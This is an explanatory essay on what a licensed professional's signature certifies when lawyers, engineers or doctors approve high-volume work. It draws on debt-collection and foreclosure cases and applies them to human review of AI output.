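# Licensed sign-off on high-volume work, and what it implies for professionals who approve AI output

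## What is a licensed professional supposed to do before signing?

Professional sign-off is the approval a licensed person gives a document or decision so that it can take legal effect. A lawyer signs a complaint before it can go forward in court, a doctor signs a prescription before a pharmacist will fill it, and an engineer seals drawings before a city allows anyone to build from them. The signatory approves the output under their own name and licence, and often produced it too. In some businesses, though, clerks, contractors or software prepare the documents, and one licensed person approves hundreds of them in a day. Debt-collection law firms, online clinics, radiology services and health insurers have all worked this way in some form. Lawmakers and companies now apply the same approach to artificial intelligence when they require a qualified human to approve what a system produces.

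### Licences and reserved acts

A professional licence is official permission to do work that the law forbids everyone else to do. Applicants usually qualify by showing that they have training or experience or have passed an exam, and they can lose the licence for misconduct. Lawyers call the restricted tasks "reserved" acts. Regulated occupations now extend well beyond law and engineering, and the OECD (2024) estimates that they make up as much as 30% of employment in some jurisdictions.

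The classic American justification for licensing is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). An 1882 West Virginia statute allowed people to practise medicine if they had graduated from a reputable medical college, had already practised in the state for ten years, or passed an examination before the State Board of Health. Anyone else who practised committed a misdemeanour. Dent had treated patients in Newburg since 1876, which gave him six years of practice rather than ten, and the board did not consider the college that issued his diploma, the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, reputable. The trial court fined him fifty dollars, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute. Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the licence.

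A licence is evidence that its holder was competent when the board examined them, but not that they applied that competence to a particular prescription or lawsuit. Their signature on the document is supposed to provide that evidence.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is unusually explicit about what a signature means in US federal courts. Every pleading and written motion must be signed by a lawyer on the case, or by the party if there is no lawyer. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances": that it has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them, and that its denials of the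 other side's facts have a similar basis. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

So the signature certifies that someone made a judgment, lets the paper into a system that would otherwise reject it, and determines who can be disciplined or sued if the paper turns out to be baseless. These functions developed at different times. According to *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), English lawyers in the time of Sir Thomas More signed pleadings only to certify that a lawyer had been consulted and that the form was correct. The idea that a signature also vouches for good grounds apparently did not emerge until the 1800s.

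The modern duty is personal. In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer named Ray LeFlore signed several papers alleging that the defendants had forged his client's signature on key documents. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis in fact and that counsel had not investigated it sufficiently, and imposed a $100,000 sanction. The Supreme Court had to decide whether LeFlore's firm could be made to pay. The majority held that only the individual signer could, because a signing lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment" and cannot leave that to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner. The current text of the rule, which Richmond quotes, does let courts sanction firms, but the signer still cannot delegate the duty.

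Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed to a more modest use for a signature, which is to give the court one identifiable person who can answer questions about a paper, perhaps years after filing.

None of this requires the signatory to guarantee that the work is correct. The Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Definitions* (2025) describe a certification as a statement that the engineer did the work from knowledge and information, following accepted procedures, and not as a guarantee. Federal courts likewise ask what a lawyer knew or should have known when presenting the paper, and try to disregard what came out later. A signatory can therefore do everything required and still approve something false. The failure that matters here is signing without forming a view of the work, which seems to be common enough, as Richmond complains that lawyers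 too often treat signing as "a rote task".

### Doing the work, supervising it, approving it

What a professional is supposed to do before signing depends on who did the work. Under Utah's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, engineers may seal a plan they prepared personally. They may also seal one that an employee, subordinate, associate or drafter prepared under a licensee's supervision, provided the engineer or principal who seals it assumes responsibility. If another licensed engineer or architect prepared the plan, they may seal it after thoroughly reviewing all of it and making any necessary corrections.

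An engineer who prepares a plan knows the reason for each choice. A supervisor knows less about any single sheet but chose the staff and the method, and can step in before a mistake becomes hard to fix. Someone who approves finished output has only that output and any supporting material that comes with it. Utah compensates for this by requiring a thorough review and a licensed original author. The second protection is missing when software or an unlicensed contractor produces the draft.

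Some engineering bodies do not accept approval after the fact as a substitute for supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional association, holds that an engineer in "responsible charge" must take part from conception to completion. Its position statement *Responsible Charge* excludes engineers who only review documents after others have prepared them and have no part in the design. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), recently removed the word "employee" from its rule on responsible charge but kept the ban on sealing any plan that the licensee did not directly control and personally supervise.

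NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping* summarises an ethics board case that shows what the ban is meant to prevent. An engineer signed and sealed a manufacturer's plans for an alarm and public address system. The plans included changes to the panel and an interface, designed by the engineer, for connecting it to existing speakers and triggers. The board found that the engineer had no part in the manufacturer's initial design and no authority over changes the manufacturer made to its drawings. The engineer had expertise and had worked on the interface, but the seal covered a system that someone else controlled.

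In England, a solicitor can delegate litigation tasks to unauthorised staff but must remain responsible for the work. The limits of this delegation were tested after the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued two people, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for unpaid fees. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), the man who signed the particulars of claim, which set out the firm's case, held no practising certificate. In September 2025 the High Court held that an unauthorised person who performs litigation tasks is conducting litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Gazette reported widespread alarm, since trainees, paralegals and caseworkers routinely do such tasks. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes its central holding that unauthorised staff may perform any of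 these tasks for a solicitor who retains responsibility for them, in which case the solicitor is legally the person conducting the litigation.

The judgment does not require the solicitor to read everything. Pump Court Chambers' *Judgment Day* quotes a passage in which the court accepted that regular meetings and sampling of staff's work may be sufficient. This makes the English supervisor responsible for a process. The American rule is quite different, because the signer must personally judge each paper and vouches for that document. Both approaches are defensible.

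### Four checks for nominal sign-off

Sign-off is nominal when the professional lacks the information, time, authority or intention needed to judge the individual case. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, similarly distinguishes "ceremonial" review from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that overloaded reviewers and fluent output make ceremonial review more likely.

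Intention is hard to observe. Four other things usually leave a trace in files, timestamps, contracts or testimony:

1. What the signatory saw. A doctor who sees a patient's full record can catch an error that is invisible on a one-page summary.
2. How long the signatory had for each item.
3. Whether the signatory could refuse without penalty. Formal authority to say no is worth little to someone who loses pay, or the contract, by using it.
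4. How often the signatory did refuse. The refusal rate is the share of items that the signatory rejects, changes or sends back.

Existing legal tests focus on information and authority. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), "human involvement" in an automated decision requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A system whose output goes through such a reviewer falls outside the state's category of automated decision-making technology, which gives businesses a reason to employ one. The definition sets no minimum review time and no expectation about refusals.

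European law has a similar emphasis. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the human be able to override the system, not merely be present. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. Those people may still be unable to use that authority in practice. *LAAF* lists an institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override among the things an oversight procedure cannot guarantee.

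### What 72 seconds can and cannot show

A signatory who has to clear 400 documents in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. If opening files, taking calls and eating lunch take up an hour, that falls to 63 seconds. Spending five minutes on each document would take more than 33 hours.

AI reduces the effort of producing work but not the time needed to review it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity.

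Still, 72 seconds is an average, and a sensible signatory would spend longer on some documents than on others. Twenty difficult documents at ten minutes each take 200 minutes. That leaves about 44 seconds for each of the other 380, which may be enough if they are simple. Renewing a long-standing prescription at an unchanged dose takes less thought than starting a new drug. And if a trained clerk has already matched every debt to a contract and a payment history, the lawyer can concentrate on the mismatches. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but sets no minimum time. Even the four seconds that a lawyer at Pressler and Pressler spent on a debt-collection lawsuit, or the 30-second refills at the online prescriber Done, can't be judged without knowing what the signatory had on the screen and what others had already verified.

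Earlier checks can reduce the time a signatory needs to reach a judgment, but under a rule like the one in *Pavelic* they cannot replace that judgment. Sampling works best when the items are similar, because even a good sample of routine cases reveals little about an unusual one.

A low refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way, since the drafters may simply be excellent. High volume makes that explanation easier to test. If one document in a hundred has a serious defect, and the defects fall at random, a batch of 400 will contain four on average, and the chance that it contains none is under 2%. A signatory who sends nothing back for a month is then almost certainly approving defective documents. Sending back four a day would not prove that the signatory is catching the defects, since they could be the wrong four. To find out, someone has to independently re-examine a sample of the finished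 documents.

### Three views of what sign-off is worth

On the most favourable view, sign-off keeps a trained person's judgment in the process. The licensed professional has training that the clerk or program lacks, and knows that their own name is going on the document. Even rare refusals can matter, because drafters who expect bad work to be returned will send less of it. If this view is right, signatories should refuse defective items more often than sound ones, and fewer errors should get through than would without them.

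A more sceptical view is that sign-off mostly just attaches a name to the work. Whoever runs a high-volume operation usually chooses the signatory, pays them and sets the daily quota. A signatory who refuses often is slow and expensive, and the operator can look for a more agreeable one. Over time, the job would go to people who rarely refuse. Evidence for this view would include a refusal rate near zero where defects are known to be common, review times too short for the signatory to have opened the file, and signatories who lost work after refusing to sign.

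The remaining view is that sign-off is valuable because it makes the signatory liable, even where review is thin. Someone who could lose their licence has a reason to insist that work is sound before it reaches them, whether or not they read each item. The majority in *Pavelic* reasoned similarly that a lawyer has more incentive to take care if they know the penalty will fall entirely on them. Marshall replied that sanctioning the firm as well might do more, by encouraging it to monitor its own lawyers. Their disagreement matters for mass-produced work because the signatory may have little say over volume or staffing. Liability can improve such work only if somebody discovers the errors and the penalty reaches a person able to change how the work is done. Under Rule 11, the judge has discretion over the sanction even when a violation is proven.

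## How much must a lawyer review before signing a mass-produced lawsuit?

Rule 11 leaves judges to decide how much inquiry is reasonable. Under American debt-collection law, courts consider whether a lawyer's name on a letter or lawsuit misled the debtor about what the lawyer had done. They call the standard "meaningful attorney involvement". To apply it, they have to find out how the law firm handled the work, so the cases contain unusually detailed evidence about high-volume sign-off, sometimes including timings to the second.

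### From a $9.42 magazine bill to a legal doctrine

The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors, including lawyers who regularly collect debts, from using false, deceptive or misleading representations. One example it gives, in 15 U.S.C. 1692e(3), is falsely implying "that any communication is from an attorney". The statute does not mention review. Judges created the review requirement by working out what "from an attorney" means when a computer produces the letter. They read the letter as the "least sophisticated debtor" would, someone who is gullible but still reads with basic care.

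Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, traces the rule on lawyer review to *Clomon v. Jackson*, a 1993 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Jackson was general counsel of a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher. The publisher supplied a computer tape of overdue accounts, and the agency merged the data into a form letter with Jackson's letterhead and a facsimile of his signature. He had approved the form and the computer procedure but had not reviewed the debtors' files or seen the letters before they went out. The court held that a lawyer's signature implies the lawyer has formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case. It added that mass-produced letters with a lawyer's signature would almost always be misleading.

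In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, explained why the false impression matters. A lawyer's letter frightens a debtor more than a collection agency's because it suggests that a lawyer has considered the case and thinks it is worth suing over. The court reasoned that if collectors want that advantage, a lawyer has to become professionally involved in the debtor's file, whereas the lawyer in *Avila* did not know who the debtors were.

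*Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) was a harder case because the lawyer had done some review. His firm checked the creditor's data for gaps and bankruptcies, and he then went through printouts for nearly all the accounts, spending perhaps a few seconds on each. The Seventh Circuit called this review "ministerial". He checked the data for errors but never assessed whether anyone owed the debt. He also had little reason to assess it, since he received a flat $2.45 per letter and never sued, according to Judge Peterson's later summary in *Natalie Rossi v. Kohn Law Firm S.C.* (2020).

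Courts have also used volume to judge whether a lawyer's claim to have reviewed each file is believable. In *Boyd v. Wexler* (2001), as Peterson recounts, a lawyer testified that he checked every debtor's file himself. His firm had three lawyers and mailed an average of more than 50,000 letters a month. That is roughly 800 letters per lawyer per working day, or about 36 seconds per letter, and all three lawyers also handled lawsuits. The Seventh Circuit held that a jury could disbelieve him.

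If the violation is creating a false impression, a firm might avoid it by telling the debtor that no lawyer has looked at the account. The Second Circuit accepted a clear disclaimer to that effect in *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005). The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, was less receptive in *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011), where the disclaimer was on the back of the letter and contradicted the front. McNulty compares such letters to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". A disclaimer is of little use in a lawsuit because it would contradict what the lawyer certifies by signing.

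### Four seconds on Daniel Bock's file

Daniel Bock ran up a credit-card debt that a company called Midland Funding later bought. Midland hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey collection firm, to recover $8,021.57. The facts about how the firm worked were almost entirely undisputed, and McNulty sets them out in order:

1. Midland sent the firm basic data electronically, including Bock's name, address, balance and recent payment dates. A department without lawyers checked that nothing essential was missing.
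2. An outside vendor ran a "scrub", an automated screen for debtors who had died, gone bankrupt or had no verifiable address. The firm's own computers ran another, looking among other things for debtors who had already paid or hired a lawyer.
3. The system put the data into a form letter, which a non-lawyer checked before it went to Bock.
4. Thirty-five days later, non-lawyers in the "Approve for Suit Department" checked the data again, along with the time limit for suing and any restrictions the client had set.
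5. A "Summons and Complaint" team, also without lawyers, confirmed the address and county, filled in a standard complaint and placed it in an electronic queue.
6. Ralph Gulko, the lawyer responsible for approving the firm's New Jersey complaints, opened it.

Gulko compared the draft complaint on one monitor with a summary of the debtor's data on the other, which included any red flags from the earlier checks. He looked no further unless something seemed unusual or incomplete. If he was satisfied, he typed "GD", for "good", which generated his electronic signature and sent the complaint on for filing. On October 20, 2011, he had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected 10.

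An eight-hour day leaves at most 43 seconds on average for each of 673 complaints. Gulko's usual load of 300 to 400 would have allowed 72 to 96 seconds each, and the days when he reached 1,000 allowed under 29. At four seconds each, he would have finished all 673 in 45 minutes, so volume alone does not explain the speed of his review.

Gulko refused about 1.5% of complaints, or one in 67. That is a low rate, but he evidently could say no. His screens limited what he could find. He could have seen a wrong balance or a bankruptcy flag, but not a missing contract or a gap in the chain of sales by which Midland claimed to own the debt, because no person or computer at the firm had checked either one. Yet the first allegation in the complaint was that Midland now owned the account. Read literally, that sentence also misidentified HSBC Bank Nevada as the defendant, which McNulty attributes to a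 form that lawyers did not have to adapt to each case.

Judge McNulty saw nothing wrong with using computers and clerks to prepare complaints, writing that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". He objected to the lawyer's review at the end. Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has drafted or carefully reviewed it, and has made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to form a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim. He based the test on Rule 11 and its New Jersey equivalent, which he used as evidence of what a signature implies. Pressler replied that its complaint was true, but McNulty called that a red herring because the false statement was the implied one about the lawyer's involvement.

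McNulty also suggested that the four seconds might have counted less against the firm if Gulko had learned the relevant contents of the card agreement and the assignment in some other way. On that reasoning, what the lawyer knows matters at least as much as how long the lawyer looks. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a New York case that McNulty relied on, Judge Mauskopf had gone further. She held that a lawyer must look at underlying material such as the contract or the client's file, that "name, rank, and serial number" data is not enough, and that another lawyer's earlier review is no substitute. McNulty preferred to state a general principle and leave the detail to later cases.

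Pressler appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer-finance law, joined the Federal Trade Commission in arguing that the standard for letters should apply equally to lawsuits, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB files supplemental amicus brief in Third Circuit FDCPA case* (2016) reported. The appeals court did not decide that question. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury even where Congress has created a right to sue. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) therefore sent the case back to determine whether Bock had such an injury.

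Judge McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had standing to sue and said he would re-enter the judgment. The damages were $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss. He defined the debtor's right narrowly, as a right to the truth about whether a lawyer reviewed the case, not a right to the review itself. The ruling is well known in the collection industry, but it came from a trial judge, and the 2016 appeal neither approved nor rejected its test.

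### When lawyers review the process and not the file

The CFPB lost a similar argument in Ohio in 2018. It had sued Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, a law firm that sent 4.2 million demand letters between July 2011 and October 2017 under the heading "Attorneys at Law". Judge Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, found that the firm did not require a lawyer to review each account. No lawyer judged whether the debt was valid or the letter appropriate before a letter went out. On the reasoning in *Nielsen*, that should have been enough for the CFPB to win.

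Nugent looked instead at the lawyers' earlier work. They investigated prospective clients, drafted the contracts, obtained warranties that the debts were valid and sampled account documents. They wrote the letter templates and the criteria for the scrubs, and dealt with questions about time limits and interest. They also trained the staff and audited their work. He concluded that the lawyers were meaningfully involved in the debt-collection process, and an advisory jury agreed. The jury had also found the letter false or misleading in some respect, but Nugent rejected that finding.

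This is close to the supervision that the English Court of Appeal accepted in *Mazur*. It is harder to reconcile with *Clomon*, because Jackson had also approved the form and the procedure. But Weltman's lawyers did much more than Jackson, and their letters made fewer claims. They carried the firm's name but no individual lawyer's signature, identified the firm as a debt collector and did not mention legal action. Still, a debtor who took the heading to mean that a lawyer had looked at the account would have been wrong.

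The CFPB's expert tested whether debtors did take it that way by showing versions of the letter to 634 people who had recently borrowed money or used a credit card. Among those who saw the original, 40% thought a lawyer had reviewed the account. The figure fell to 20% when the letter described the firm as offering "collection services", and to 13% when it used only the initials WW&R. Nugent did not find the expert credible and stressed that 20% believed a lawyer had reviewed the account even when the letter didn't mention lawyers. But that group was the baseline, and the original heading seems to have doubled the share who believed it. Nugent's stronger criticisms were that the survey never defined "reviewed" and did not ask whether the belief would affect anyone's decision to pay. The expert also somewhat weakened the CFPB's case by testifying that he had been "meaningfully involved" in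 the survey, though he had left the interviews and recruitment to others.

Nugent's separate reason for ruling against the CFPB was that it had not shown that the lawyers' name influenced a single payment. The firm had handed over more than a million recorded calls, but the CFPB cited none of them as evidence of confusion or harm. Richard Cordray, who ran the CFPB when it sued, had also weakened its case by approving similar letters from the same firm when he was Ohio's attorney general.

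Weltman sent 4.2 million letters over 75 months, or about 56,000 a month. If the 25 or so lawyers in its consumer department had done nothing else, they could have spent roughly four and a half minutes reviewing each account. That helps explain why a firm would have its lawyers work on the scrubs instead. But a lawyer did have to review the account before Weltman filed a lawsuit, so the decision does not show that supervising the process is enough for a complaint.

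### The collection bar's objections

Collection lawyers have attacked the doctrine as a judicial invention because the phrase "meaningful attorney involvement" appears nowhere in the Act. McNulty answered that he was only interpreting the words "from an attorney", as judges do with any statute. His answer is more convincing for letters than for lawsuits because, as Peterson pointed out, a complaint is "from" its signer in a way that a letter is not. A company can sue only through a lawyer, who must then stand by the allegations and may face sanctions if they are frivolous. On this view, a lawyer makes a document their own by taking responsibility for it, even if someone else drafted it, whereas *Bock* also requires the lawyer to have exercised judgment.

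Pressler also argued that a poor review harms only the client, which does not get the legal work it paid for. McNulty disagreed, reasoning that a debtor who believes a lawyer has examined the claim and found it sound may pay for their own lawyer, or accept a bad settlement because they can't afford one.

A better objection is that once a case is in court, the court's own procedures protect the defendant. McNulty took this seriously but held that the statute was too broad to exclude lawsuits. Those procedures also do less for consumers who don't defend themselves, and the CFPB later found that Pressler had won the vast majority of its lawsuits by default for that reason. In those cases, nobody on the other side tests the evidence, and the signing lawyer may be the only lawyer who ever looks at the claim.

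Lawyers also worry about privilege. To defend a review, they may have to disclose what the client said or their own assessment of the case, both of which are normally confidential. This is a problem if a court wants to examine the lawyer's reasoning, but it was less of a problem in *Bock*, where the important evidence was a computer record of how long the file was open and a description of what appeared on the screens.

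There is no defined minimum for this review, and the Second Circuit expressly declined to set one in *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), an earlier appeal in the case that Mauskopf later tried. Collection Advisor's *Requirements Based on the Hanna Consent Order*, a trade column, complained that lawyers had learned from *Bock* only that four seconds was too little. The complaint is fair, but a minimum time would not help much, since a lawyer could meet it by leaving a file open. A list of documents to read would be more useful, and the CFPB began including such lists in its settlements in 2016.

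### The documents the CFPB made lawyers read

The CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm, in 2014. According to JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, the complaint alleged that the firm filed more than 350,000 lawsuits between 2009 and 2013 with eight to 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff, and that its lawyers rarely if ever spent more than a minute on each complaint. The CFPB alleged that one lawyer signed over 130,000 complaints in two years, which is about 260 every working day, or less than two minutes each. The firm also dismissed over 40,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2014, and the CFPB believed it often did so because it could not substantiate its claims.

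The judge refused to throw the case out in July 2015, holding that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts before they file. The firm then settled for $3.1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) allows the firm to sue only if the attorney of record has done the following:

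- logged into the consumer's account, so that the software records the access;
- reviewed original account documents that show at least the consumer's name, the last four digits of the account number and the amount claimed, plus the contract terms if the claim is for breach of contract;
- confirmed, by methods with a record of reliability, that the time limit has not expired, that bankruptcy does not bar the claim, and that the consumer's identity and address are correct;
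- certified in writing or in the software that the lawsuit complies with the order.

The firm must also have either a document the consumer signed to open the account or a record of the consumer using it. If the client bought the debt, the firm needs a list of every previous owner and, for each transfer, an authenticated bill of sale that specifically refers to the debt. Nobody at Pressler had checked these papers in Bock's case. Yet the order does not list the bills of sale among the documents the attorney must personally review. The lawyer only has to certify compliance, which implies that the firm has them. The order also does not cap the number of lawsuits a lawyer may sign or set a minimum time for each.

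In April 2016, the CFPB found that Pressler's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. Its order barred the firm from suing without obtaining and reviewing account-level documents that show the debt is accurate and enforceable, and required an electronic record that the firm was following this procedure. Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer For Failing to Review* notes that the firm must also put account information in the court file before it obtains a final judgment by default. The judge can then check that information when the debtor does not appear. The firm and two partners paid $1 million. New Century, a debt-buying client that had supplied many of the cases, paid $1.5 million under a separate order.

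The case against Forster & Garbus, a New York firm, was more about missing documents than speed. The CFPB's complaint (2019) described the familiar combination of automated scrubs and non-lawyer staff. The CFPB's *Forster & Garbus, LLP* puts the volume at more than 99,000 lawsuits from 2014 through 2016, filed by fewer than a dozen lawyers. Divided evenly among eleven lawyers, that is 12 lawsuits each per working day, or 40 minutes per lawsuit if they did nothing else. Forty minutes is ample for a simple debt, but the CFPB alleged that the firm had documents to support only a fraction of the debts, and more time would not have let the lawyers review documents the firm didn't have. The firm settled in January 2023. It agreed to obtain proper supporting documents before suing and to pay $100,000, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Settles Pending Meaningful Attorney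 Involvement Lawsuit* (2023).

These penalties were small relative to the number of lawsuits. Hanna paid less than $9 for each suit in the complaint, and Forster & Garbus about $1. The new duties probably cost the firms more than the penalties did, because finding and reading documents adds work to every case.

The orders bind only the firms that signed them, but they drew mixed reactions from others in the industry. Collection Advisor considered the Hanna order's definition of meaningful involvement arguably positive because it finally gave firms a clear rule. Burr & Forman's *Do We Want the CFPB to Regulate the Practice of Law?* objected that a federal agency was now deciding which documents a lawyer must review before filing, which had been a matter of professional judgment. The objection has some force, since states license and discipline lawyers. But lawyers can exercise little judgment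 if their firm has no documents for them to review.

In May 2019 the CFPB also proposed a general rule, a safe harbour in Regulation F, its debt-collection regulation. It would have protected a law firm if a lawyer personally drafted or reviewed the court paper, personally reviewed supporting information, and concluded that the claims had a proper basis in fact and law. The wording largely followed Rule 11 and did not specify any documents the lawyer had to review, so it would have settled less than the Hanna order did. The CFPB left the safe harbour out of the final regulation in 2020.

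### Who can still bring a case

Debtors now find it harder to enforce the doctrine themselves. The Kohn Law Firm won Discover Bank a judgment of several thousand dollars against Natalie Rossi in Wisconsin. She then sued the firm in federal court because its lawyer, Kirk Emick, had spent only five minutes and 42 seconds on her case. Judge Peterson dismissed her suit for lack of standing. Rossi said she would have disputed the debt if she had known how little work Emick had done. But she admitted that she owed the money, could not name a defence, and testified that her decision not to hire a lawyer had nothing to do with Emick's signature.

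Bock had not denied owing his debt either, and McNulty held that the deception itself was a sufficient injury. Peterson, who was bound by different appellate decisions, required some real effect on the debtor. He noted that a plaintiff would have a stronger case if a proper review would have revealed a defect in the lawsuit. Under that requirement, a firm may fail to meaningfully review any of its lawsuits, but only debtors who can show that this affected them can sue in federal court, and they have to discover the effect without the lawyer's help. State courts can also hear claims under the Act and need not follow the federal standing rules.

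Peterson added that Rossi would have lost anyway. Emick reviewed each file twice, before and after paralegals drafted the complaint. He confirmed that the firm had the account terms, that the monthly statements matched the debtor and that the final balance was right. He also checked for payment plans and claims of identity theft. A lawyer who spent five minutes and 42 seconds on each complaint, about 85 times as long as Gulko spent on Bock, could sign 84 in an eight-hour day.

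The court also mentioned that Emick had rejected 652 proposed complaints in a year. Without the total he reviewed, that number is weak evidence of how strict he was. At ten rejections a day, Gulko would have exceeded it in about 13 weeks. The better evidence for Emick is that he had access to the account terms and statements, so he could have caught errors that Gulko's screens would never have shown.

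The Second Circuit ruled similarly in February 2023, in a case about a collection letter from the Mandarich Law Group. The debtor argued that non-lawyers or software had done most of the review and that the whole process could have taken less than a minute. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that the court ruled for the firm and repeated that there is no minimum review time. The court said judges should weigh what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the review took, and whether the decision to send the letter involved any legal judgment. Mandarich had a written "Attorney Meaningful Involvement Procedure". Its lawyer attested in an affidavit to following the procedure and concluding that the client owned the account, the debtor had incurred the debt, and there was no sign of bankruptcy or fraud. The order is not binding precedent, but it suggests that a firm can defend a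 very quick review if it can show what the lawyer looked at and decided.

A government agency can enforce the law without finding a debtor with a concrete injury, but it needs the staff and the will to investigate. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the CFPB's employees, which set off a long court fight over the agency's future.

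## What happened when courts and agencies demanded a lawyer's certification?

Debtors and regulators usually challenge a lawyer's review after the firm has sued. A court or agency can step in earlier by refusing to act on a document until a lawyer certifies it. New York's courts did this for home foreclosures in 2010, and filings fell by more than three-quarters, though they later recovered. In 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began requiring foreign trademark applicants to have an American lawyer, which created a market for the use of lawyers' names. Federal courts already required a signature on everything lawyers file, but since 2023 they have received signed briefs that cite cases invented by AI. These invented citations have kept increasing despite larger penalties.

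### New York's foreclosure affirmation

In late summer 2010, news organisations reported that bank employees were "robo-signing" foreclosure documents. The employees claimed to have personally reviewed thousands of files in far less time than reading them would take. Some of the documents contained factual errors or fraudulent notarisations.

Some lawyers did much the same. Steven J. Baum P.C., then the largest foreclosure firm in New York, filed over 100,000 cases between 2007 and 2010. According to the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces $4 Million Settlement With New York Foreclosure Firm*, Pillar Processing, a company Baum had set up with no lawyers on staff, prepared the complaints. A lawyer at the firm then verified each one, stating that they had read it and knew its contents. For a time, the lawyers signed stacks of verification pages in advance, to be attached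 to complaints they often never saw. Even after that stopped, they kept verifying complaints without reading them. Many complaints said that the client owned the mortgage when the firm had no document to prove it.

Lawyers were already signing statements in these cases, and at the state's largest foreclosure firm those statements meant nothing. On October 20, 2010, Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman announced that lawyers would have to sign another one. The form attached to the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2010) was much more specific. Under penalty of perjury, the lawyer had to name a representative of the lender and give the date they had communicated. The representative had to have told the lawyer that he or she had personally reviewed the lender's records and the court papers, and had confirmed the facts and the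 notarisations. The lawyer then had to inspect the papers, make "other diligent inquiry", and certify that everything was complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. A note at the top warned that lawyers could face discipline for wrongful filings.

The requirement immediately reduced foreclosure filings. According to the court system's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts*, average monthly residential filings fell from 3,500 to 775, and in Westchester County they fell from about 200 to 30. Several large banks had also paused foreclosures that autumn to check their own paperwork, which probably explains some of the early drop, but filings stayed low long after the banks resumed. *All Foreclosure Filing Trends* (2014), a court system table that also includes non-residential cases, shows 47,823 filings in 2009, 16,772 in 2011 and 25,411 in 2012.

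Many of the missing cases had been filed but had not reached a judge. A lender in New York starts a foreclosure by filing and serving a summons and complaint, but no judge is involved until someone files a request for judicial intervention. In new cases, the affirmation was due with that request, so a lender that couldn't produce the affirmation could still sue the homeowner and then do nothing. The court system's *2012 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* concluded that many lenders were doing this, and that the best explanation was that they could not comply with the affirmation requirement.

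Court staff called the stalled cases the "shadow inventory". MFY Legal Services' *Thousands of New York Homeowners Denied Access to Foreclosure Settlement Conferences* (2012) tracks a group of cases that lenders filed in Brooklyn and Queens in November 2010 and March 2011. In August 2011, 87% of them were in the shadow inventory, and 43% were still there the following May. The delay hurt homeowners, whom the rule was supposed to protect, because the court scheduled a settlement conference, where they could negotiate lower payments, only after the lender filed the second paper. Until then, interest and fees kept accumulating.

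Filings in 2011 and 2012 were about 53,000 below what they would have been at the 2009 rate. It is hard to say how much of that fall was delay and how much was lenders deciding not to sue. Courts in New York City found more than 7,500 stalled cases, but clerks in other counties had no easy way to count theirs.

Lenders could not put off the lawyer's affirmation indefinitely if they wanted to foreclose. In *LaSalle Bank N.A. v Mirville* (2011), a bank asked Justice Rivera of the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, to move a 2009 foreclosure forward. He ruled that he would dismiss the case permanently unless the bank's lawyer filed the affirmation within 60 days.

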